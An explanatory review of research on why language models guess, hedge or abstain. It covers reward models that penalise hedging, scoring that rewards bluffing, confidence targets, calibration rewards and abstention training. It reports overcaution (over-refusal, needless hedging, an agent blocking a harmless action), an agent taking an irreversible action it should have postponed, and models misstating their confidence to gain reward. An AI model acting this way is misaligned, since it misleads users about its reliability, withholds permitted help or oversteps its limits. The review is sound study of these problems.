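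Both remedies reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with little or no loss of accuracy. On school maths problems, the first remedy cut the Llama model's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with standard RLHF. As a control, Leng and colleagues trained a model to give confidence scores during RLHF but kept the original reward model. Its calibration was worse than with either remedy, which suggests that correcting the reward improved calibration more than this training alone.

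Neither remedy checks answers against the facts. The second treats an answer with an above-average reward as correct, so a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly gets a higher reward when the language model expresses more confidence in it. The experiments also measure confidence as a number that the prompt requests. In ordinary use, people rarely ask for a number, and the model expresses doubt in words or not at all.

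### One hedge and five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the effect of verbal hedging by comparing answers that began "The answer is …" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". The questions came from four sets covering general knowledge, reasoning and maths.

With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for the added uncertainty, they proposed that a reward model competent at a task should rank the four possibilities like this:

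r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

An unhedged correct answer should rank highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer. Hedging adds unnecessary doubt to a correct answer, but it warns the reader when the answer is wrong.

The ranking doesn't settle how unsure a model should be before it hedges, because that depends on the size of the gaps. Let a be the reward lost by hedging a correct answer and b the reward gained by hedging a wrong one. A model with a probability p of being right earns more on average by hedging when

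p < b / (a + b)

Suppose hedging lowers the reward by a when the answer is right and raises it by b when the answer is wrong. If a and b are equal, hedging has the higher expected reward when the answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. If b is three times a, that threshold rises to 75%. But if the reward model also scores the plain version higher when the answer is wrong, b is negative, and the plain version scores higher however likely the answer is to be wrong.

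Fein and colleagues found something close to this. The table shows how much each reward model's accuracy dropped, in percentage points averaged over the four question sets, when the model had to choose between a hedged correct answer and an unhedged wrong one. It also shows how often each model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For both measures, the second figure is for the model after the correction described below.

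| Reward model | Accuracy drop, before → after | Prefers hedged wrong answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 2.4% → 47.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 6.1% → 69.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 2.9% → 82.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 28.3% → 80.4% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 37.6% → 48.9% |

The average drop before correction was 22.6 points. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 46.3% of the time. A language model trained on its scores would often get more reward for a plain wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

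The DeBERTa model, the only one of the five that Zhou and colleagues had tested, has the smallest penalty for hedging here. It is also by far the weakest at telling good answers from bad, so it had less accuracy to lose. The newer and far more accurate reward models still penalize hedging.

AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the plain version 62.6% of the time. But in most cases, the penalty for hedging barely depended on whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer higher 99.7% of the time when it got the question right and 98.6% of the time when it got the question wrong.

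### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. Before it produces a score, a reward model turns the request and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state. The correction finds the direction in which this state moves when an answer contains a hedge, then removes that movement. It has three steps:

1. Collect the internal states for a few hundred answers with the hedge and the same answers without it.
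2. Subtract the average plain state from the average hedged state and scale the result to a length of 1. Call this direction p.
3. For every new answer with state h, replace h with h − α(p · h)p before calculating the reward.

The product p · h measures how far the state lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of this to remove. Setting α = 1 removes all of it. For example, if a state had only two numbers, (5, 2), and hedging affected only the second, the corrected state would be (5, 0). The same answer with and without a hedge would then have similar corrected states and get similar rewards.

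The correction removed nearly all of the average accuracy penalty. It also made the reward models' preference for the plain version depend more on whether they could answer the question. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the plain version of the correct answer on 65.4% of the questions it could answer and 33.7% of those it could not. Every model showed this pattern overall, though not on every question set. On the maths questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the plain version 60.8% of the time when it had ranked the answers wrongly.

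Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, stayed at about 70% after the correction, although the statistical test was designed only to rule out a loss of 5 points or more. The effect carried over to hedges other than the one used to define the direction. When the original and corrected reward models preferred different RewardBench 2 answers, GPT-5.1 judged that the corrected models' choices expressed more uncertainty.

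In a related experiment, completely removing the confidence directions helped one reward model and harmed another. Fein and colleagues labelled correct and incorrect answers with low, medium or high confidence, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had chosen the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, complete removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the directions seem to have held useful information about whether an answer was right as well as a bias.

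Fein and colleagues showed that the reward models' penalty for hedging is easy to find and remove, but they did not train a language model with the corrected rewards. It is therefore unclear whether such a model would hedge only when it should. It might, for example, add "I'm not entirely sure" to every answer if the phrase no longer lowered its reward and occasionally raised it.

### When one correction feeds another bias

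Some of the same researchers gave a more general reason for caution in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when developers stop rewarding one unwanted feature, training can push the model harder towards another that the reward model also scores highly.

Their main example is a penalty on length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and repeated each version four times. The heaviest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, and accuracy on MMLU held steady. But on TriviaQA, where the model must produce an answer instead of picking one, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%.

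Lamparth and colleagues suggest that hedging connects the length penalty to overconfidence. A hedge uses up tokens and already lowers the reward model's score, so a length penalty further discourages hedging during training. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence came from worse answers, which the loss of hedges alone would not produce. Results also varied widely across the four repetitions, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for final accuracy. The researchers measured the probabilities that the model stated on request, not the hedges or refusals in its ordinary answers.

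The paper also proves that testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has worked. In the proof, the reward is the sum of two unwanted features and true quality, and the correction deletes the first feature. Four starting models share a reward model and a test set, so their test scores are identical. Yet training improves one cleanly, improves another while changing the second unwanted feature, and makes the other two worse. The outcomes differ because the features are correlated differently in each starting model's answers.

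Take length and confidence as the two unwanted features. In this simplified setting, deleting length from the reward changes the confidence of the trained model's answers by

−ρ / β

standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. If its longer answers tend to contain more hedges, ρ might be −0.3. With β = 1, deleting length then raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. The formula also works in reverse, so deleting the reward for confidence would make answers longer by the same amount. A hedging correction could therefore produce wordier answers as a side effect, even if the corrected reward model passed every test on fixed answers.

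Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases of this kind, including Fein and colleagues', and found that none was published with enough evidence to rule out such side effects. They retested Fein and colleagues' correction for length by using each reward model to select the best of 64 answers to a prompt. On a set of open-ended requests, the correction improved the choices of four of the five reward models and worsened those of the fifth. They did not run this test on the hedging correction.

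One result from the same experiment is hard to explain on the rater-preference view. Without a length penalty, RLHF left stated confidence (81% before, 80% after) and accuracy (56%) essentially unchanged. Yet the reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, strongly prefers plain answers to hedged ones, and β was only 0.02. At that β, even a mild preference should have had a large effect, according to the formula for the ideal trained model.

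Several things could explain why it didn't. The training lasted only 600 steps, and a stated probability is different from a hedge. Meta had also already post-trained the starting model, which was overconfident before the experiment began, whereas Leng and colleagues started from models without RLHF and saw calibration worsen. But the result shows that a biased reward model does not always make a language model more overconfident.

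### Open reward models and private ones

The reward models in these experiments are all open, and none of the five that Fein and colleagues tested has more than 8 billion parameters. The companies behind the leading assistants generally keep theirs private, so outsiders can observe only the behaviour of the finished models. The switch from hedges to strengtheners in text-davinci-003 is what one would expect if OpenAI's reward model at the time had a similar bias.

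But the bias varies too much among open reward models to assume its size in a private one. The three Skywork models share a training method but use different underlying models, and their penalties range from 23.1 to 30.6 points. Developers can also correct a bias they know about, and sometimes they overcorrect. Some newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, mark down long answers even when they are correct.

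The finished models of 2023 also differed in how often they hedged. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT models used clearly more strengtheners (expressions of certainty) than hedges, Claude-2 was more balanced, and Claude-Instant and the smallest LLaMA-2 model used more hedges than strengtheners. If all their makers' reward models penalised hedges equally, these differences must have come from other parts of training.

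The stock caveats in assistants' prose are surprising if reward models penalize doubt. One possible explanation is that the experiments test doubt about a particular answer, while a general caveat may look conscientious to a rater. Rewards can also make models unhelpfully cautious. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a model trained with a length penalty and a different reward model came to refuse too many requests.

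## The view that grading rewards guessing

Grading against an answer key avoids human raters' preferences about wording, but it still rewards guessing if "I don't know" earns no credit. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of this kind of scoring. On most tests, a model that admitted ignorance instead of guessing would score lower.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares models to students who write down a plausible answer in an exam because a blank earns no points. People learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences. But developers judge language models mostly by exams, so the models behave as if every question were an exam question.

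### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it gives every response either 1 or 0 and always gives 0 for abstaining. They assume that the model knows this rule but doesn't know which answer is correct. Abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever the model believes:

1. Abstaining scores 0 for certain.
2. At least one of the plausible responses is correct, and there are finitely many of them. The model's probabilities of being correct, added up over all the responses, therefore come to at least 1.
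3. So at least one response has a probability above 0, and giving it has an expected score above 0.

A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003 points, while declining to answer scores zero. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to models that search the web. When their search finds no answer, they still score higher on average by guessing.

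Over a whole test, the gain from guessing can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose two models correctly answer the same 600 questions out of 1,000. On the other 400, the first model answers "I don't know" and the second guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time. On average, the second model gives 40 more correct answers and 360 false ones, so it scores 64% to the first model's 60%.

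Even a developer who never trains on a benchmark may use its scores to choose between datasets, algorithms and versions of a model, and so keep the version that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests will solve the problem. They say one extra test could discourage models from overusing "Certainly" at the start of answers, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But saying "I don't know" lowers a model's score on every test with binary grading, and a few new tests are unlikely to outweigh all the others.

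### Ten influential benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that were prominent on leaderboards in June 2025. Eight came from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two, the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level exam Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, while a fair response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with an invented fact.

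Several of the benchmarks also use language models to check answers, and these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which rewards bluffing even more than the proof implies.

The figure of nine out of ten slightly overstates the case because it includes IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding commas. "I don't know" would rarely be a sensible reply to such instructions, so binary grading gives a model little reason to invent facts. The survey also can't show which scores companies use internally, although Kalai and colleagues note in the 2026 version of the paper that Google and OpenAI report results on many of these benchmarks.

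Some tests do reward abstention. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correct answer to many questions is that nobody can tell from the information given. HELM includes BBQ on its safety leaderboard, but not on the capabilities leaderboard that it lists first. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

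### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's own models show how an accuracy ranking can favour the one that guesses. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions whose grader sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model should ideally answer as many questions as possible correctly while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. Developers nevertheless often report accuracy as the headline result. In the plain-language companion to their paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two models on all three outcomes:

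| Outcome | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues similarly compared GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, and o4-mini was again more accurate, at 20.6% to 16.0%. They then added a line to each question in which they told the models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, which showed that the older model had led because it guessed more often. When GPT-5-mini guessed, it gave nearly ten additional wrong answers for every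 additional right one.

These results show that ranking models by accuracy rewards guessing, but they don't show that such rankings caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in other ways. They also show that a developer can resist the incentive. OpenAI released a model that declined half the questions while most leading benchmarks still gave no credit for declining.

In an earlier OpenAI test, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more SimpleQA questions unattempted than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. The opposite would be more likely if reinforcement learning for reasoning always encouraged guessing. OpenAI suggests that reasoning may help a model identify questions it can't answer correctly. The number of unattempted questions also depends heavily on how OpenAI scored abstentions during training.

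### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty. Each question comes with a confidence target, t, and an instruction to answer only if the model is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

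p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 only when p is greater than t, so the model does best by following the instruction. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the best choice changes as the target rises:

| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
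| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The September 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2. The correct value is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which the 2026 version gives. The mistake would change the best choice for some answers. With a penalty of 2, answering at 70% confidence would have an expected gain of 0.1 points, even though the model was instructed to abstain. With a penalty of 3, it would have an expected loss of 0.2 points.

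A test can create the same incentive without negative marks. In the 2026 version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns the target, t. If t is 0.75, a model that is 60% sure of its answer scores higher by abstaining (0.75 points) than by answering (0.6 points on average).

Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, and researchers have used them in specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, and to state them in the prompt. If the penalty is hidden, a heavy one favours cautious models and a light one favours bold models, so developers are unlikely to agree on its size. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can do best at every setting by adjusting how often it answers,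 an ability Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers under different penalties, without asking the model to put a number on its confidence.

There is little evidence so far that the major benchmarks have adopted the idea. The example of new scoring that Kalai and colleagues give in the 2026 version comes from a developer's own report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used a "net score" that adds 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, which is equivalent to a fixed target of 50%. Kalai and colleagues suggest also stating that rule in the prompt.

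### How models respond to a stated penalty

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether confidence targets would make a known remedy for hallucination, a consistency check, more attractive to developers. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Each arrow in the table shows the change when the researchers added this check. The last column gives the average score per question when the prompt stated a confidence target of 0.5, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.

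| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated target of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors for every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would always reject it. The same developer would always adopt it if the penalty for errors was stated. The check also helped slightly when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, but then the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

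Stating the penalty improved some models' scores even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 per question when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. All four models abstained more as the target rose, but not nearly enough. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, every model scored below zero without the check, so it would have done better by refusing every question.

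Smaller models may not respond to the target at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. At a target of 0.75, they abstained on an average of 20% of short factual questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without that line and by 0.8 points with it.

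One possible reason is that the models couldn't tell how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by showing a model its own earlier answer and the probability that the answer was correct, then asking whether to give it or abstain under a stated target. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.037. A model whose choices shifted only gradually around the right threshold could score about 0.22, so even by a lenient standard these models barely used the target.

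Moon's results show how tests of this kind can be misread. The jump from 20% to 91%, reported alone, would have made the models look cautious, when they were mostly reacting to the mention of abstaining. The four frontier models did respond to the target, so the failure may be limited to smaller models, but Moon's study tests more carefully whether a model follows the rule. For example, it checked whether a model ever declined a question at a low target and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if the model's confidence in its answer hasn't changed. In the worst case, a model made such inconsistent choices on 40% of the questions.

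### Rewarding accurate confidence

A stated penalty only changes the instructions to a finished model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward during training instead. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, gives an answer and then states its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

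reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the ordinary binary reward. The second subtracts the Brier score, a measure that meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

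The second part is smallest when q equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. That leaves p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60% and only 0.20 if it states 100%. Under the binary reward, the expected reward would be 0.6 in both cases, so the model would gain nothing by stating its true chance.

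The logarithmic score also rewards honest forecasts, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so it would not work in place of the Brier score. A model that honestly stated 60% confidence would have an expected reward of about −0.07, but it could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version does not create this incentive.

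They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two needed to answer them, and another third lacked both. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions covering facts, common sense, science and maths.

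| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced calibration error by about 90% compared with the binary reward, and accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. On the other tests, it cut the error by just over half. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on maths problems, calibration error on maths fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

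A model could achieve low calibration error by stating 62% confidence for every question, if it was right 62% of the time. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one; chance would give 0.5. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the binary reward scored 0.50 and the RLCR model scored 0.69. RLCR taught the model something about which answers to doubt, although 0.69 is far from perfect.

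The figures for the binary reward fit the grading view well. The model had an accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect if it always claimed to be completely certain. But it was trained only to answer, and the researchers asked for its confidence only when they tested it, so some of the gap between the two methods may reflect a lack of training in stating confidence. A separate model that they trained to judge the first model's answers achieved a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, so much of the improvement is possible without changing the original reward, though this requires running two models.

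In one version of RLCR, Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500 examples that included written analyses of uncertainty, then used reinforcement learning on maths problems. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on subjects other than maths dropped significantly. They suspect that the imitation stage made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

RLCR also doesn't teach a model to abstain. The model always gives its best guess, even when it rates the guess as probably wrong, and the reader or another program has to decide whether to use it.

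### Rewarding abstention itself

Other researchers have rewarded abstention directly, with mixed results. Moon reviews several of these studies. Che and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to abstain on everything when reinforcement learning includes abstaining as an option. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on a range of stated penalties, and it responded only weakly to them. Models trained for one penalty each did better when the penalty was high.

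The scoring formula can explain the collapse into constant abstention. Suppose that early in training a model gets 40% of questions right and can't tell which ones. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, answering everything earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points per question. Abstaining on everything earns 0, so it is the better policy for this model. But once the model stops answering, it no longer receives rewards that could teach it which questions it can answer.

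Prompts alone can also make a model too cautious. Moon cites *I-CALM* (2026), which found that an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions. Another study in Moon's review found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set the confidence threshold for answering at only 10%.

Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain according to the stated target. The model did not apply the rule consistently to targets absent from its training, and adding one line to the prompt stopped it from abstaining. A second version, trained on four targets instead of two, answered fewer questions as the target rose but still often broke the rule it was trained on. Results were more predictable when a separate program applied the threshold, by estimating the chance that an answer was correct and withholding the answer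 if the estimate was too low. But the estimates have to be adjusted for the questions being asked. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at a target of 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

### Knowing when to abstain

These failures support an objection to the grading view, that a better scoring rule doesn't make a model better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Suppose two models would each get 60% of a test right if they answered everything. The first has 90% confidence in half its answers and 30% in the rest, and is right at those rates. The second has 60% confidence in every answer. Binary grading gives both a score of 0.6. With a target of 0.75, the first model answers only the half it is more confident in and averages 0.3 points per question over the whole test, while the second abstains throughout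 and scores 0. The new rule rewards the first model for distinguishing its stronger answers from its weaker ones, but it doesn't give the second model that ability.

Defenders can reply that nobody has much reason to develop this ability while tests ignore it. RLCR supports them, because the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when the reward depended on this. Moon's results suggest a further obstacle. Even when the prompt gave the models the probability of being correct, they didn't compare it with the target, so better estimates of that probability alone would not have made them follow the rule.

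The evidence that grading causes guessing is also less direct than the proof might suggest. The proof establishes that guessing is the best way for a model to maximise its score, but not how strongly benchmark scores influence the models that companies release. No experiment has changed the scoring on the main leaderboards and observed what developers did next. Leng and colleagues found that RLHF with a reward model trained on people's preferences worsened calibration, so binary tests can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

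The explanation also doesn't cover every case of fluency bias. When a model is asked to label a review and gives a chatty answer, a test that checks for the exact word "positive" gives it no points, so binary grading should discourage that failure. The proposed scoring has no separate reward for asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people can also signal uncertainty by hedging or leaving out doubtful details, and that a three-way choice between correct, wrong and "I don't know" is incomplete.

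### When users want a guess

Users may also prefer a guess to an abstention. Someone trying to remember the title of a film would probably welcome a suggestion with a 30% chance of being right, because they would recognise the correct title, but someone asking about the weight limit of a lift would not. A confidence target can be set low for the film and high for the lift, but as Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely state a target when they ask a question. Even a model that follows stated targets perfectly would have to work out the stakes from an ordinary request, and a test that always states the target doesn't measure that skill.

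A model could give its guess with a confidence figure, as RLCR does, and let the user decide whether to rely on it. Kalai and colleagues object that some people disregard low-confidence warnings, so withholding a doubtful answer may be better in many applications. They also point out that stated probabilities can sound absurd in conversation, such as being 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. A phrase such as "I would guess" could sound more natural, but their scoring rule can't yet give credit for it.

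## The view that these are separate failures of ability

Better scoring can reward a model for admitting ignorance, but the model still has to recognise when it is ignorant. The ability view holds that missing skills like this one fully explain why fluent answers win over precise or cautious ones. If a customer asks how long the flight to San José takes, a travel agent who has never heard of the city in Costa Rica will give the time to the one in California. She does this because she doesn't know she needs to ask which city the customer means, not because she prefers smooth answers to careful ones.

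A model that can't tell which birthdays it knows will give a date for all of them, and a model that loses track of a format rule will write an ordinary sentence. These answers read well because language models produce natural prose more reliably than anything else. Their correct answers are written in the same prose, so on this view the writing simply stays fluent when a more demanding skill fails.

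### Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK

DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DeepSeek" is a good example of a separate failure of ability. Kalai and colleagues got similar results from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with some answers as high as 7. A bias toward fluent wording can't explain the mistake, because "There are 2" is no smoother than "There is 1". Probability might still contribute, since people probably ask this kind of question mostly about repeated letters.

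The task is hard because the model receives tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's models split "DEEPSEEK" into four tokens, D/EEP/SEE/K, and turn each one into a list of numbers. The list for "EEP" doesn't spell out its letters, so the model must have learned separately that "EEP" contains no D. People face a similar problem when asked how many Es are in 17. The digits don't show any, so most people would have to spell out "seventeen" to find all four.

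DeepSeek-R1 does the equivalent when it spells out the word in its chain of thought. In the passage that Kalai and colleagues quote, it leaves out one of the Es, but this doesn't affect the number of Ds. V3 couldn't do this because the prompt asked for the number "with no commentary".

Kalai and colleagues classify this as a "poor model" error, meaning that a model either can't represent a pattern or hasn't learned it well. Their extreme case is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the two before it. Suppose it has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". In both cases it sees only "out of", so it can't tell them apart. For questions with exactly one right answer, they prove that

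err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where C is the number of possible answers and opt is the lowest error rate that any model of this type can achieve on the Is-It-Valid test. Here C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the trigram model must be wrong at least half the time. Both endings are equally fluent, and no change in rewards would help. The model needs to see more of the sentence.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the question's unfamiliarity may also have contributed to the miscounting, but they think the model's limitations matter more, because R1 counts correctly and presumably learned from similar text.

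But V3 was asked for a number only "if you know". It therefore made two mistakes, miscounting and answering a question it couldn't answer reliably. The ability view can explain the second mistake only if V3 also couldn't recognise its own limits.

### Recognising a name

Researchers have studied this kind of recognition most closely for names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, each active on only some kinds of text.

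A few features were active almost only on known names, and a few others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues altered the internal state of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names:

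- **Strengthening the unknown-name feature** raised refusals to almost 100%. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.
- **Removing the unknown-name feature** from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.
- **Strengthening the known-name feature** reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, though, the model had declined to answer a question about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, and now invented an answer.

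The unknown-name feature also reduced the attention that later parts of the model gave to the name, which interferes with retrieving facts about it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In 2025, Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. "Can't answer" features are active whenever the model is replying to a user, unless features for familiar names and topics suppress them. The model correctly said that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but when the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. When they strengthened the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport for Batkin. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested doubt.

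The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and suppressing those features enough made the model decline to answer.

This is good evidence for the ability view. The model seems to have invented an answer because it treated a familiar name as a sign that it knew the answer, not because the invented title read better than an apology. However, the researchers had to change the features far more than they normally vary, and strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that their features may be specific to recalling facts, so the same mechanism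 may not affect how models handle format rules or ambiguous requests.

However, the findings don't support lack of ability as the whole explanation. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base model, and post-training seems to have connected them to refusals. Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". A model can therefore have a usable signal that it lacks the answer and still guess, until training changes how it responds.

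### Too much caution

An unreliable sense of familiarity should cause errors in both directions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 questions and not to another 100, and its sense of familiarity is wrong for 20% of each group. It will invent 20 answers and refuse 20 questions that it could have answered. Making the model more cautious reduces invented answers but adds refusals, so reducing both requires a more accurate sense of familiarity.

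Models make both kinds of error, too much caution and too little. Gemma 2B's chat version refused almost every question about basketball players, so Ferrando and colleagues had to leave players out of one analysis. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether models acting on a user's behalf hold back when they should, describes one model that carried out an irreversible action it should have postponed. In another task, the same model blocked a harmless action by asking an unnecessary question.

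The two kinds of error don't seem to be equally common. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, some answerable and some not. The models were generally right when they abstained, and their main fault was answering when they should have abstained. An unreliable signal doesn't explain this imbalance by itself. Something must also make the models too willing to answer, and the grading view offers one possible explanation.

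Needless hedging is harder to measure, because a hedge may be justified. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a student experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a judge model scored hedging from 0 to 4:

| Addition to the question | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to mention caveats | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| None | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Demand for a straight answer | 0.00 | 0.43 |

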